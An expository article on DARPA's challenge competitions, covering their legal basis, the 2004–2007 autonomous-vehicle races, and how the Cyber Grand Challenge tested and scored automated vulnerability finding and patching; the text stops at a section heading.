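# DARPA challenge competitions as publicly funded testbeds for AI

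## What a DARPA challenge is

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a research agency of the US Department of Defense, founded in 1958. Since 2004 it has run competitions that it calls challenges. DARPA sets a task, builds a test for it and offers cash prizes. Teams enter autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles or programs that repair other programs, and the teams with the best-scoring systems win the prizes. Past challenges have dealt with radio communication, disaster robots and underground exploration. Current challenges listed on DARPA's *Challenges* page include mass-casualty triage, heavy-lift drones and robotic surgery.

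Three series are most directly relevant to artificial intelligence. In the driving challenges, driverless vehicles had to cross a desert in March 2004, when the best covered 7.5 of 142 miles, and again in October 2005, when five finished; in 2007 they had to drive through a mock city, and six of eleven finished (DARPA, 2014). In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to a final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, machines had to find and repair flaws in software written for the contest while attacking one another. ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh start-up, won. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from August 2023 to August 2025, teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs, and teams had access to commercial large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. Team Atlanta won.

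### How it differs from a research contract

DARPA normally funds research through contracts, grants and similar agreements, according to its *Contract Management* page. Researchers submit proposals, and the agency pays for the work it finds promising, even if that work later fails.

In a challenge, DARPA first describes the result it wants and how it will test for it, then lets anyone eligible try, and pays afterwards. Economists call this kind of award an inducement prize, which a sponsor promises in advance for a stated result and pays only to those who achieve it. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course within ten hours. None did, so DARPA kept the money. The sponsor also does not have to guess which approach will work, a point Tom Kalil, a White House science official, made in a 2012 speech quoted in Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting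 Innovation*.

A DARPA challenge shifts risk to the teams. According to DARPA's report to Congress (2006), teams in the 2005 race could not charge their expenses to a government contract, and they could use publicly funded resources such as test ranges or software libraries only if every other team could too. The team leader had to be a US citizen, and 195 teams from 36 states and three foreign countries applied. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) admitted people of all nationalities so long as each team included a US citizen or permanent resident, but excluded government bodies and the companies helping DARPA run the contest.

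After the second race, DARPA no longer kept contracts and prizes separate. Payment records it has released show development contracts with eleven organisations in September 2006, a year before the mock-city event, most of them worth about $1 million. For the Cyber Grand Challenge, the Federal Register's *Announcement of Competition Under the America COMPETES Act* (2013) described a "Proposal Track" for teams with DARPA research awards and an "Open Track" for teams that funded themselves and received a cash prize if they reached the final. The AI Cyber Challenge offered up to seven small businesses $1 million each for a concept paper of at most twenty pages, before they had shown a working system. The top prizes therefore depended on results, but the rest of what teams received did so only loosely.

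DARPA does not treat every hard problem as suitable. Defense Media Network reproduces five questions that the agency's leadership has used to screen candidates:

- Can the problem be stated in enough detail to make a competition out of it?
- Could more traditional means solve it?
- Who benefits from a solution, and by how much?
- Is a solution physically possible?
- Are there clear metrics of success?

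The last question matters a good deal for safety, which has few clear metrics. A companion list from 2017 gives the reasons for holding a challenge, including attracting new researchers, encouraging students, informing Congress and enhancing the DARPA "brand". The list does not include measuring how good the systems are. Measurement serves those other goals, which matters when someone later reads the scores as an evaluation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, experts see prizes as an option alongside grants and contracts, not a replacement for ordinary funding.

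### The law behind the prizes

Congress created the power to pay these prizes in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, as section 2374a of title 10 of the US Code. The version reprinted in DARPA's 2006 report to Congress let the Secretary of Defense, acting through DARPA's director, award cash for research, technology or prototypes with a possible military use. The agency had to advertise widely and choose the winners competitively. It could award no more than $10 million in prizes per fiscal year, and any competition paying out more than $1 million needed the approval of the under secretary responsible for acquisition.

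In 2003, DARPA decided to use its prize authority for ground vehicles. It had reviewed a 1999 National Academy of Engineering report on inducement prizes, and Congress had set a goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The $1 million prize in 2004 was the most DARPA could offer without the under secretary's approval, which it received for the $2 million prize in 2005.

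Congress has since loosened the terms several times, as the U.S. Code's *Editorial Notes* show. In 2014 it replaced the yearly ceiling with a $10 million ceiling on any single cash prize. In 2017 it dropped the expiry date, which it had already postponed several times. In 2021 it turned the ceiling into a threshold above which prizes need approval, and in December 2025 it doubled the amounts. The section, now numbered 4025, sets no absolute limit on the size of a prize in the version in force in November 2026 (U.S. Code, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*).

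The two software contests ran under a different law, section 3719 of title 15. Congress passed it in the 2010 reauthorisation of the America COMPETES Act, and it covers nearly every federal agency.

| | Section 2374a, as printed in 2006 | Section 4025, November 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 3719 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold a competition | Secretary of Defense through DARPA's director | Secretary of Defense through senior research and acquisition officials and the Defense Innovation Unit | Head of any federal agency outside the legislative branch |
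| Yearly ceiling on prizes | $10 million | None | None |
| Total cash prizes that need higher approval | Above $1 million | Above $2 million | Above $1 million |
| Extra step for very large prizes | None | Approval for a prize worth more than $20 million | 30 days' notice to Congress above $50 million |
| Expiry | September 2007 | None | None |

Section 3719 of the U.S. Code, *Prize competitions*, sets further terms that affect what a challenge can leave to the public. Before announcing a contest, an agency must have the prize money appropriated or committed in writing by an outside source. Judges may have no financial interest in any entrant. The agency must also explain in a regular report to Congress why a prize was preferable to a contract or a grant. The government gains no rights in what a team invents unless the team agrees in writing. DARPA made such agreement a condition of entry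 to the AI Cyber Challenge final, and every finalist had to publish its system under an open-source licence.

### What comes out of a challenge

A DARPA challenge produces a testbed, scoring infrastructure, a set of competing systems and a community of people who have worked on the same problem.

The testbed is the environment in which the systems run. In 2005 it was a 2.5-mile qualifying course at a California speedway and 132 miles of desert track. DARPA's *CGC* page describes the Cyber Grand Challenge testbed as a computer network with no outside connection, carrying programs that nobody had analysed before. Both testbeds were designed to be unfamiliar to the entrants. DARPA closed the desert area to teams more than two months before the 2005 race and gave them the exact route two hours before the start. Such a testbed loses some of its value after its first use because later entrants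 can prepare for it.

Scoring infrastructure is all the rules, software, instruments and judges that turn behaviour in the testbed into a score. The 2005 race needed a tracking network with towers on four hilltops, spread over 500 square miles, and more than 200 staff in the last two weeks. Every vehicle carried a radio-controlled emergency stop, which also timed the runs. DARPA had bought that equipment for the 2004 race and refurbished it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, software did most of the scoring by receiving each team's submissions, running them and returning a verdict, and people carried out audits afterwards.

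The teams own the competing systems, subject to any rules on publication. The research community is harder to define. More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 semi-finalist vehicles of 2005, and DARPA expected the Cyber Grand Challenge to help create a lasting research community. In its ten-year retrospective, DARPA credited the first race with creating such a community but acknowledged that the driving challenges' effect on the industry is not easy to quantify. The systems, the community, the testbed and the scoring infrastructure can each outlast the competition or disappear soon after it. For anyone who wants a standing test of AI systems, what happens to the testbed and scoring infrastructure matters more than who won.

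### The vocabulary of the software contests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. A common example is a program's failure to check the length of incoming text before copying it into a fixed space in memory. Text that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the text carefully may gain control of the program.

People can disagree about whether a flaw is exploitable, so DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) uses a narrow definition of a vulnerability that software can check automatically. Each target program comes with one or more harnesses, small programs that pass supplied data into the code under test. A flaw counts as a vulnerability if some input, entering through a harness, makes the program crash. That input is the proof of vulnerability. The scoring software feeds it in again and rejects the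 submission if the crash does not recur reliably. The definition is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it excludes any weakness that no harness can reach or that never causes a crash.

The organisers planted some of the vulnerabilities in the contest, imitating flaws from real software. DARPA calls these "synthetic". Others were already in the open-source code by accident, and teams could score for those too. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day if the program's developers do not yet know about it.

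Fuzzing, the oldest automatic way of finding crashes, means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for it to fail. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. DARPA wrote its harnesses in the format of a widely used fuzzer, libFuzzer, and checked every proof with it. A team could have entered with little more than existing fuzzing tools, which is presumably why the contest rules gave prizes only to teams that beat a baseline of the best publicly available technology.

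A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw and leaves its proper functions intact. The second requirement matters because, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory remarked in its guide to the Cyber Grand Challenge, defending software would be easy if one could disable everything it does. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the scoring software applied each patch, rebuilt the program and tested its ordinary functions before checking whether the flaw was gone.

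A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds software flaws, proves they exist and repairs them without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge pitted such systems against each other in capture the flag, a game that human security experts had long played. Each competitor runs a server holding the same programs and some secret data, the "flags", and tries to protect its own flags while reaching those of its opponents. In DARPA's version, a referee program awarded points for keeping flags safe, keeping the defended programs working at normal speed, and proving vulnerabilities in opponents' software. Each successful proof counted as a captured flag.

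### Capability and safety

Nearly all of these scores come from capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do at its best. Safety evaluation tests whether a system avoids unacceptable behaviour, including behaviour that is rare or appears only under pressure. One fair success is enough to show that a system can do something, but uneventful runs, however many, show only that failure is not very frequent under the conditions tested.

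In the 2005 qualifying rounds, 23 of the 43 vehicles on the speedway course finished at least one run, but only five finished all three. The first figure shows how many machines could drive the course. The second is more relevant to whether they could do so reliably enough to be safe around people, though it rests on just three attempts at a route the teams had received in advance. DARPA separated these questions in its report to Congress. It said the finishers had conclusively demonstrated autonomous travel over rugged ground at useful speeds, but that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge".

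A DARPA challenge differs from a red-teaming contest, in which the organisers supply a system and pay entrants for each failure they find. In a DARPA challenge, a team profits when its own machine performs well in front of the judges, so it has no reason to look for the conditions under which the machine would do harm.

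## How self-driving vehicles were tested in the desert and in a mock city

In the 2004 and 2005 driving challenges, vehicles had to follow a given route across open desert within ten hours, and the fastest would win. In 2007, they had to drive through a series of checkpoints on the streets of a disused air base while sharing the road with other moving cars and obeying California traffic law.

### The desert race of 2004

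DARPA supplied the desert course as a computer file. Under the April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, the file listed a series of waypoints, how far a vehicle could stray from the line between them, and speed limits for some stretches. With the route already set, a vehicle had to stay within this corridor and avoid any obstacles in it. The corridor could be as narrow as ten feet, and in places it was too narrow to follow by satellite positioning alone. Teams could not send signals to their vehicles once they were on the route.

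DARPA would stop and disqualify any vehicle that crossed the edge of the corridor, and could disqualify one for exceeding a speed limit. Missing the deadline at certain waypoints also ended a vehicle's race. The rules banned designs that relied on crushing obstacles or pushing them aside.

Fifteen vehicles competed on 13 March 2004. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse when it met sagebrush, and some never moved. Carnegie Mellon University's entry went furthest, covering a little over seven of the 142 miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. The course was so difficult for these vehicles that the results barely distinguished good designs from poor ones. The April 2003 rules had also provided for little screening beyond a technical paper and a short demonstration drive the day before the race.

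### Choosing the finalists of 2005

DARPA screened applicants much more thoroughly for the second race. It received 195 applications, 160 of them from new teams, but its land permit and the practical difficulties of running the event limited the field to 25 vehicles. DARPA narrowed down the applicants in three stages.

Applicants first had to send a five-minute video of their vehicle, and 136 did. At least two technical staff scored each video on the suitability of the vehicle, its sensors and navigation, and its chances of finishing. DARPA then chose 118 teams to visit. In May 2005 two officials spent two and a half hours with each team and watched its vehicle make three runs over a standard course of about 200 metres, with turns and obstacles. They scored how well the vehicle kept within the boundaries, avoided obstacles and held a reasonable speed, and also assessed the team's management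 plan. Forty teams advanced. Nine more got a second visit in August, and three of those also advanced.

The 43 semi-finalists then spent eight days at the California Speedway in Fontana. The 2.5-mile track imitated features of the desert, including a narrow cattle gate, a steep hill, a vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite signals. Each team had at least three attempts. DARPA chose the best 23 for the race and set their starting order by qualifying performance.

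DARPA later compared these early scores with results in the desert. It reported a "significant correlation" between video scores and final performance, said that site-visit results also correlated well with the later stages, and described performance in qualifying and in the race as "highly correlated". It gave no coefficients. The comparison also covers only teams that DARPA let through, so nobody knows how far the 18 teams it rejected after the videos, or the 75 it rejected after the visits, would have driven. The finding is still useful to anyone designing a test, because a site visit costs far less than a desert race and 200 metres of driving gave some indication of performance over 132 miles. The early results predicted the performance of individual vehicles only loosely. Mojavaton, from Colorado, was the first vehicle to attempt the speedway course and completed it, but drove only 23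 miles of the desert course.

### The race of October 2005

A team that knows a course in advance can survey it, record its bends and rocks, and send out a vehicle that mostly replays the recording. This was partly possible in 2004, because maps of the permitted routes were public, as Team Overbot's *Public document archive* records, and the April 2003 rules prohibited surveying the route only in the last two hours before the start. In 2005 the area was closed and teams had two hours' notice of the route, which was too short to survey a course that took about six hours to drive at the permitted speeds.

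Every finalist therefore faced the same course on the same day without having practised on it, and each had already shown in qualifying that it could drive. This made the race a fair test of driving over unseen terrain, though of a familiar kind. The teams knew they were preparing for desert, they had seen at the speedway what sort of obstacles to expect, and the course file again gave the vehicles their route. Each vehicle ran only once, so the race could not show how often it would have repeated its result.

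DARPA chose the route to reproduce conditions that US forces met overseas. It began on a dry lake bed and passed through underpasses and tunnels, by more than 50 utility poles and around more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees. In many places, a vehicle that left the centre of the track soon got stuck in soft sand. Near the end, the route descended Beer Bottle Pass, which was steep and narrow with a sheer drop on one side.

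Every vehicle had a radio emergency stop with two modes, which the 2003 rules define. The normal mode stopped the vehicle but left its systems running, so that it could carry on when the signal ended. The disabling mode shut down the engine. A DARPA crew in a pickup truck followed each vehicle with a stop transmitter, while a 40-person operations centre watched all of them through the tracking network. Vehicles started five minutes apart to keep them separated. Either the truck crew or the centre could stop a vehicle if danger seemed to be developing. Stopping a vehicle protected people, but it also meant that the test could not show whether the vehicle would have recovered by itself.

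Five vehicles completed the course. Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the first of two Carnegie Mellon entries. The second Carnegie Mellon vehicle and one sponsored by a Louisiana insurance company also finished within ten hours. The fifth vehicle, a military truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 miles per hour, which works out to nearly 13 hours of driving. DARPA stopped it at sunset for the safety of the crew following it and let it finish the next morning.

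All but one of the 23 finalists beat the best distance of 2004. Most still fell far short of the leaders, however. The sixth-placed vehicle covered 81 miles, and 13 vehicles got no further than 26. DARPA's results list each vehicle's distance and the finishers' average speeds, but not what caused the other vehicles to fail.

### Moving the test into traffic

In 2007 DARPA changed the task. Its director, Tony Tether, wanted vehicles that drove as well as someone with a California driving licence, according to *DARPA announces semi finalists in robot challenge*. As first announced, the task was to drive 60 miles through traffic in under six hours while obeying traffic laws (Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute, *Urban Challenge*, 2006). The 60-mile figure was nominal, and Stanford's vehicle recorded just under 56 miles in the final.

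DARPA again selected teams in stages. *2007 Urban Challenge*, by Princeton's student team PAVE, describes a video that had to show the vehicle making an emergency stop, following a lane and passing a parked car. In May, DARPA cut the field from 89 teams to 53 and began site visits, according to Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007).

| Stage | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 195 | 89 |
| Teams chosen for a site visit | 118 | 53 |
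| Semi-finalists | 43 | 35 |
| Finalists | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that completed the course | 5 | 6 |
| Length of the final | 132 miles | About 60 miles |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 6 hours |

The qualifying event, at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, had three test areas. In area A, the vehicles had to merge into and out of two-way traffic on a tight circuit. In area B, they drove 2.8 miles through a neighbourhood, passing through a stretch of parked cars and obstacles called "The Gauntlet" and pulling into and out of a parking space. Area C had four-way stop junctions, where a vehicle had to work out whose turn it was, and roadblocks that forced it to turn round and find another route. Professional drivers supplied the traffic and sounded their horns to alert officials to aggressive driving, and the self-driving vehicles hit one of their cars during the eight days.

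The criteria penalised vehicles for driving too cautiously as well as too recklessly. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) reproduces the list, which has separate items for collisions, stop lines, distance from other vehicles, precedence at junctions and "excess delay", so a vehicle could lose marks for waiting for a perfectly safe gap.

DARPA had planned a final for 20 teams, according to Electronic Design's *DARPA Chooses Urban Challenge Semifinalists* (2007), but admitted only 11. It presumably judged the others unfit to share a road with human drivers, so qualifying served as a safety threshold as well as a ranking.

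### The final and its penalties

The final took place on 3 November 2007. DARPA released the 11 robots one by one onto the streets of the base, together with 30 Ford saloons whose drivers sat inside safety cages. A chase vehicle followed each robot, and its driver could pause or disable the robot by radio.

DARPA again kept part of the test secret. It gave the teams a digital map of the roads on 1 November but withheld each vehicle's mission, the ordered list of checkpoints it had to visit, until five minutes before its start. Teams could prepare with the map in the meantime. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), the paper on Stanford's vehicle, reports that the team spent three hours correcting the map by hand against an aerial photograph that DARPA had also supplied, adding about 400 waypoints to the original 629.

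Around 150 officials judged the driving by the 2007 *California Driver Handbook*, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge*. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) explain in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* that dangerous or mistaken behaviour added time to a vehicle's total. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), members of the winning team, write in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* that any unsafe or illegal manoeuvre could also eliminate a vehicle. DARPA's account of the day does not list the penalty for each infraction, so it is hard to tell how much speed could make up for bad driving.

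Five vehicles left the race early. DARPA stopped TerraMax just before it would have driven into a building. Officials removed the University of Central Florida's entry after it pulled off the road into a carport. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* reported from the course that the vehicles from Team AnnieWay and Intelligent Vehicle Systems were eliminated for driving so slowly that they held up traffic. Caroline, a German vehicle, retired after a collision.

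Six vehicles finished, but Urmson and colleagues note that three of them, from Cornell, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Pennsylvania, needed some human help. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the $2 million first prize, Stanford's Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third.

According to DARPA's account at the time, Junior crossed the finish line first, with Boss a minute behind. Officials spent the night reviewing infractions and elapsed times, and Boss came out about 19 minutes ahead in adjusted time. According to DARPA's current page, Boss crossed first and Junior arrived 19 minutes later, which looks like a confusion of the adjusted times with the order of arrival.

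The vehicles' records include problems that even 150 judges missed. Boss went into its error-recovery routines 17 times. In 14 of those cases the mildest routine was enough, and a bystander would generally have noticed nothing. In two others, software faults made the planning system treat a clear lane as blocked, and Boss made needless U-turns that added two miles to its drive. Odin drove partly off the road for short periods because of a satellite positioning error, but still finished third.

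### The collision between Talos and Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed at a junction. Both suffered minor scrapes but finished the race. The two teams had kept detailed logs, and they published a joint analysis of the collision.

Skynet reached the junction first. Its software had drawn the lane as straight segments between DARPA's waypoints, which fitted a sharp bend badly, and concrete barriers filled much of the lane as drawn. Skynet then braked because a sensor error produced an obstacle that did not exist. The false obstacle disappeared after about two seconds, but it affected the planner for long enough that the planner classified the lane as blocked. The vehicle backed up, tried again, failed to find a path and stopped to wait.

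Talos was behind Skynet and should have queued behind Skynet's chase vehicle. A bug in its map-drawing software had made the lane three metres too wide, so Talos found room to drive past the chase vehicle and up to the stop line. It checked there for moving vehicles with priority, found none and set off round Skynet. Its software treated an object as moving only above three metres per second, because at lower speeds sensor noise made stationary objects appear to move. Skynet was about to move forward at half that speed, so Talos would treat it as stationary.

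As Talos drew alongside, a small change in Skynet's sensor data made Skynet's path appear clear again, and Skynet moved off. Its planner ignored Talos, which was outside the lane as Skynet had mapped it. Talos turned right to line up with the road ahead and cut in front of Skynet. Talos's software detected that its path was blocked 550 milliseconds before contact, and DARPA's pause command came 400 milliseconds before contact. Human supervision with a stop button had worked in other encounters that day, but these vehicles were already too close for it to prevent the collision.

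Each vehicle's behaviour made some sense given what its software had inferred. A vehicle can safely treat a slow object as stationary if the object is a barrier, and can ignore a car outside its lane if that car stays there. Neither assumption would have caused trouble on an empty course. The fault appeared because two vehicles built by different teams met at an awkward moment, which cannot happen in a solo timed run.

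Fletcher and colleagues also listed seven collisions and close calls between robots during the race.

| Time into race | Robots | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming robots | DARPA paused vehicles until the others had passed |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben began to move into a lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider | DARPA paused Ben in time |
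| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned across Talos's path | Talos braked, and DARPA paused both |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Talos tried to pass Caroline, which was moving slowly forward | Collision |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both set off across the same junction | Talos braked and swerved, without help from DARPA |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Talos cut in front of Skynet | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Talos, Ben | Talos turned across Ben's path | Ben stopped |

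MIT's vehicle, Talos, appears in five of the seven incidents. That count may be inflated, since the list draws on the race webcast and vehicle logs, and its authors knew MIT's logs best. But in the collisions with Caroline and Skynet and the close call with Ben, Talos's software mistook a slowly moving vehicle for a stationary object. Fletcher and colleagues attribute the Skynet crash to an unlucky combination of assumptions. The details were unlucky, but the same weakness appeared three times in one race, so the crash was not just bad luck. Stanford's vehicle, Junior, had a related problem. It began to pull alongside a robot waiting at a stop sign because its software did not register that the robot was in its lane. Montemerlo and colleagues cite the case as an example of how hard it is to tell a waiting car from a parked one.

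Human drivers handle this by guessing what others intend. After Skynet stopped in the wrong lane early in the race, the driver of a chase vehicle mounted the kerb to get round it, although there was room to pass on the road. Traffic drivers told DARPA that they had started watching the robots' front wheels because they could not make eye contact with them.

According to the analysis, earlier stages of the test had also shaped the vehicles. MIT's software originally tried to identify cars as cars. During DARPA's site visit in June 2007, it briefly lost track of a vehicle waiting at a junction, treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and went ahead of it. In response, the team stopped trying to recognise vehicles and sorted objects only into moving and stationary ones. Both teams had also tuned their robots to get into lane quickly. This helped in the heavy traffic of area A, but in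 the final it led Talos and Skynet towards the same space on a one-way road, where there was no oncoming traffic to avoid.

Stanford's team had a similar problem. Junior had been too cautious in qualifying, so the team reduced the gap it required before merging. In the final, Junior pulled out in front of a robot travelling at 20 miles per hour, close enough that chase-car drivers paused the other vehicle. DARPA later ruled the manoeuvre legal, but the team concluded that it had set the gap too small for faster traffic. In both cases, engineers fixed a fault exposed at one stage of the test, and the fix caused a different fault later.

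### What the pauses concealed

Because DARPA paused the other vehicle, nobody found out whether Junior's gap was large enough. DARPA often intervened in this way. Junior spent 1 hour 18 minutes of its race on pause, none of it at its own team's request. For about 26 minutes of that time, it was held back because other robots were stuck or had crashed. The longest of these waits, just over ten minutes, was behind a two-robot accident. DARPA allowed for pauses in the timing and credited Junior with 4 hours 29 minutes, although it took 5 hours 23 minutes from start to finish.

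Adjusting the clock kept the race fair, but the driving that the pauses prevented was never tested. Junior had special routines for getting out of traffic jams. As a last resort, they let it plan a path to a nearby waypoint without regard to traffic rules, so a safety assessor would want to see them more than any other part of its behaviour. The team had tested these routines extensively before the event, but Junior almost never used them in the final, largely because DARPA stepped in whenever traffic jammed.

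The course also had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and no drivers who meant to cause trouble. Urmson and colleagues thought neither systems engineering nor automated software checking was good enough yet to validate self-driving vehicles before release. Montemerlo and colleagues were unsure whether their own robot, or any other in the race, would have behaved sensibly in a prolonged traffic jam.

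## How the Cyber Grand Challenge tested and scored automated cyber defence

Officials judged the driving challenges by watching the vehicles, but the Cyber Grand Challenge produced far too many attacks and patches for people to assess, so software did the scoring. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) describe the formula they designed and what happened when teams adapted their strategies to it. They wanted a score that favoured no particular technique, gave teams no incentive to collude, and imposed the pressures security products face in ordinary use.

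### A computing environment built for the contest

The programs ran on DECREE, the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux. Linux has several hundred system calls, which programs use to request services from the operating system. DECREE had seven, which let a program end, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers. Programs could not open files. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which then ran the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, pointed out that a DECREE program given the same inputs and starting conditions would always behave the same way. A referee could therefore repeat an attack and expect the same result.

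DECREE programs could not run on any other system, and they communicated through custom protocols. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), this forced the competing machines to work out what each program did without relying on knowledge that people had given them. It also made the contest safer, since an attack on DECREE software was useless elsewhere. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the third-placed team thought DECREE's simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest feasible. That simplicity also limits how far the results apply to ordinary software, which uses files, many more system calls and usually far more code.

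Each program's author planted at least one vulnerability, typically a mistake in handling memory. The author also supplied a proof of vulnerability, a correctly patched version, and a generator that could produce thousands of tests of the program's normal functions. Competitors received only the compiled program, without its source code. For example, Lok Yan of the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a text game in which the player helps a character called Bob escape from inside the program. In *Challenge Information*, Yan lists its main flaw as a stack-based buffer overflow, the overlong-input flaw described earlier.

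### The formula

Both the qualifier and the final used the same basic formula for each program:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Price and colleagues scored each team by multiplying three terms, so that a team could not win by excelling at just one. Availability measured whether the patched program still worked, security measured whether it resisted attack, and evaluation rewarded the system for proving vulnerabilities.

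| Term | Qualifier, June 2015 | Final, August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (0 to 1) | The lower of functionality and performance. Performance starts to fall once a patch adds more than 10% to processor time or memory, or 40% to file size | The same, but with limits of 5% and 20%, and with delays from network filters included. Zero for one round after a patch |
| Security | 0 if the program blocks none of the organisers' proofs, otherwise 1 + (R + C)/2 | 2 if no rival proves a vulnerability in that round, otherwise 1 |
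| Evaluation | 2 if the system proves a vulnerability in the original program, otherwise 1 | 1 plus the share of rivals it successfully attacks |
| Total | Sum over all programs | Sum over all programs and rounds |

In the qualifier's security term, R is the share of the organisers' proofs that the patched program blocks. C is 1 if the program blocks every proof submitted by rival teams, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patch blocks one of the organisers' two proofs and all the rivals' proofs. Its security score is 1 + (0.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75. If its availability is 0.8 and the system has also proved a flaw in the original program, the total is 0.8 × 1.75 × 2 = 2.8.

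The functionality score depended on the share of tests a program passed, out of at least 1,000. The performance score depended on whichever of memory use, processor time and file size had increased most, with file size counting a quarter as much as the other two. DARPA compared each patched program with a version patched by a human expert, so it knew that an acceptable repair existed. Both scores fell more than proportionally as a program failed more tests or used more resources, and a program that needed twice the memory or processor time scored zero.

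### The 2015 qualifier

The qualifier began at noon Eastern time on 3 June 2015. Teams competed online and had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs. Five of the programs were diagnostic and did not count towards the ranking. DARPA published an encrypted list of these five in advance and released the key afterwards, so teams could check that DARPA had not chosen them after seeing the results. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archives the 131 programs and the leading teams' submissions.

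The machines had to reason without human help. Team members could restart a crashed server, but no one who had studied the contest programs could then change the system.

| Strategy, carried out perfectly | Score per program |
|---|---|
| Patch the program and prove a vulnerability | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Patch only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Prove a vulnerability only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Return the program unchanged | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |

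These cases show that competitors had to defend their programs and could earn a bonus for attack. The organisers tested each program with their own proofs, so one that still had its planted flaw would fail even if no competitor had noticed the flaw.

DARPA also designed the formula to resist cheating. Because entry was open and online, one competitor could secretly register several teams. The extra teams might plant flaws in their own patched programs for the main team to find, so DARPA gave no extra credit for breaking several rivals' programs. They might also submit many attacks containing a secret keyword that the main team knew to block, so DARPA gave no credit for the number of rival proofs a patch withstood. DARPA accepted only one proof per program, since a system could otherwise trigger the same flaw in thousands of slightly different ways and claim credit for each.

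Team Shellphish found a weakness in the scoring that a team could exploit without colluding with others. In the qualifier, a proof of vulnerability succeeded if it made a program crash. The team's CGrex tool located the instruction that crashed and inserted a check before it, so that the program shut down cleanly instead. Another tool, Fidget, spread out the program's variables in memory, which disrupted the assumptions an attack relied on. The team acknowledged that such obscurity worked extremely well because attackers could not adapt their proofs to the patches. A patch could therefore earn a high security score by stopping particular attacks without correcting the underlying mistake.

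Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes the opposite problem, in which a capable system did badly because its developers misjudged how it would be scored. The security company's system found vulnerabilities in 65 programs, the second-highest number, and successfully patched 94. But DARPA kept its performance-measuring tools secret to stop teams from gaming them, so Trail of Bits measured its patches itself. It decided memory was the main problem and reduced memory use in ways that took more processor time.

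| | Company's own measurement | Official measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Median extra processor time | 33% | 76% |
| Median extra memory | 69% | 28% |
| Total score | 106 | 21.36 |
| Place | 2nd | 9th |

The overhead figures in the first column are for Trail of Bits' worst patching method. Only seven teams advanced, so the company missed the final. It could have checked its patches against the official tools in two practice events, but its patching system was not fully working until after the second. Slow patches lowered its total much more than any inability to find or block vulnerabilities did.

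### The 2016 final

Seven systems competed on a conference-centre stage in Las Vegas, each running on a high-performance computer DARPA supplied. An air gap separated the computers from outside networks, and *Communications of the ACM* reported that a robot handling Blu-ray discs provided the only data link out. DARPA left all the cables in view to show the audience there were no hidden inputs, according to its *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT*.

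The game ran for 96 rounds, from 9 a.m. until shortly after 6 p.m. according to Lunge Technology's timestamps. Each system defended its own copies of the same contest programs, which ran as network services. DARPA introduced and withdrew 82 services over the day, planning to keep each in play for at least ten rounds. A system could submit attacks, patched programs and filters that inspected incoming network traffic. Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), it could not see which rival had sent a given piece of traffic.

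Attacks also had to do more than in the qualifier. An attacker had to either crash a service while setting two processor values agreed with the referee, which showed that it could take control, or read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data, which simulated stealing information.

The organisers dropped their own proofs from the score because they expected patched programs to change as the game went on, making prepared attacks obsolete after the first round. A team's security score then depended entirely on whether its rivals' attacks succeeded. Price and colleagues illustrate the effect with an active team facing one that does nothing.

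| Active team's strategy | Active team's score | Inactive team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and attack | 4 | 1 |
| Patch only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 |

The example leaves out the penalty for installing a patch. A team that did nothing earned nothing in the qualifier, but in the final it received a security score of 2 each round for every service that no rival exploited. Until a rival exploited it, an unpatched service with a known, planted flaw therefore received the same security score as a perfectly repaired one.

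### When a patch was worth its cost

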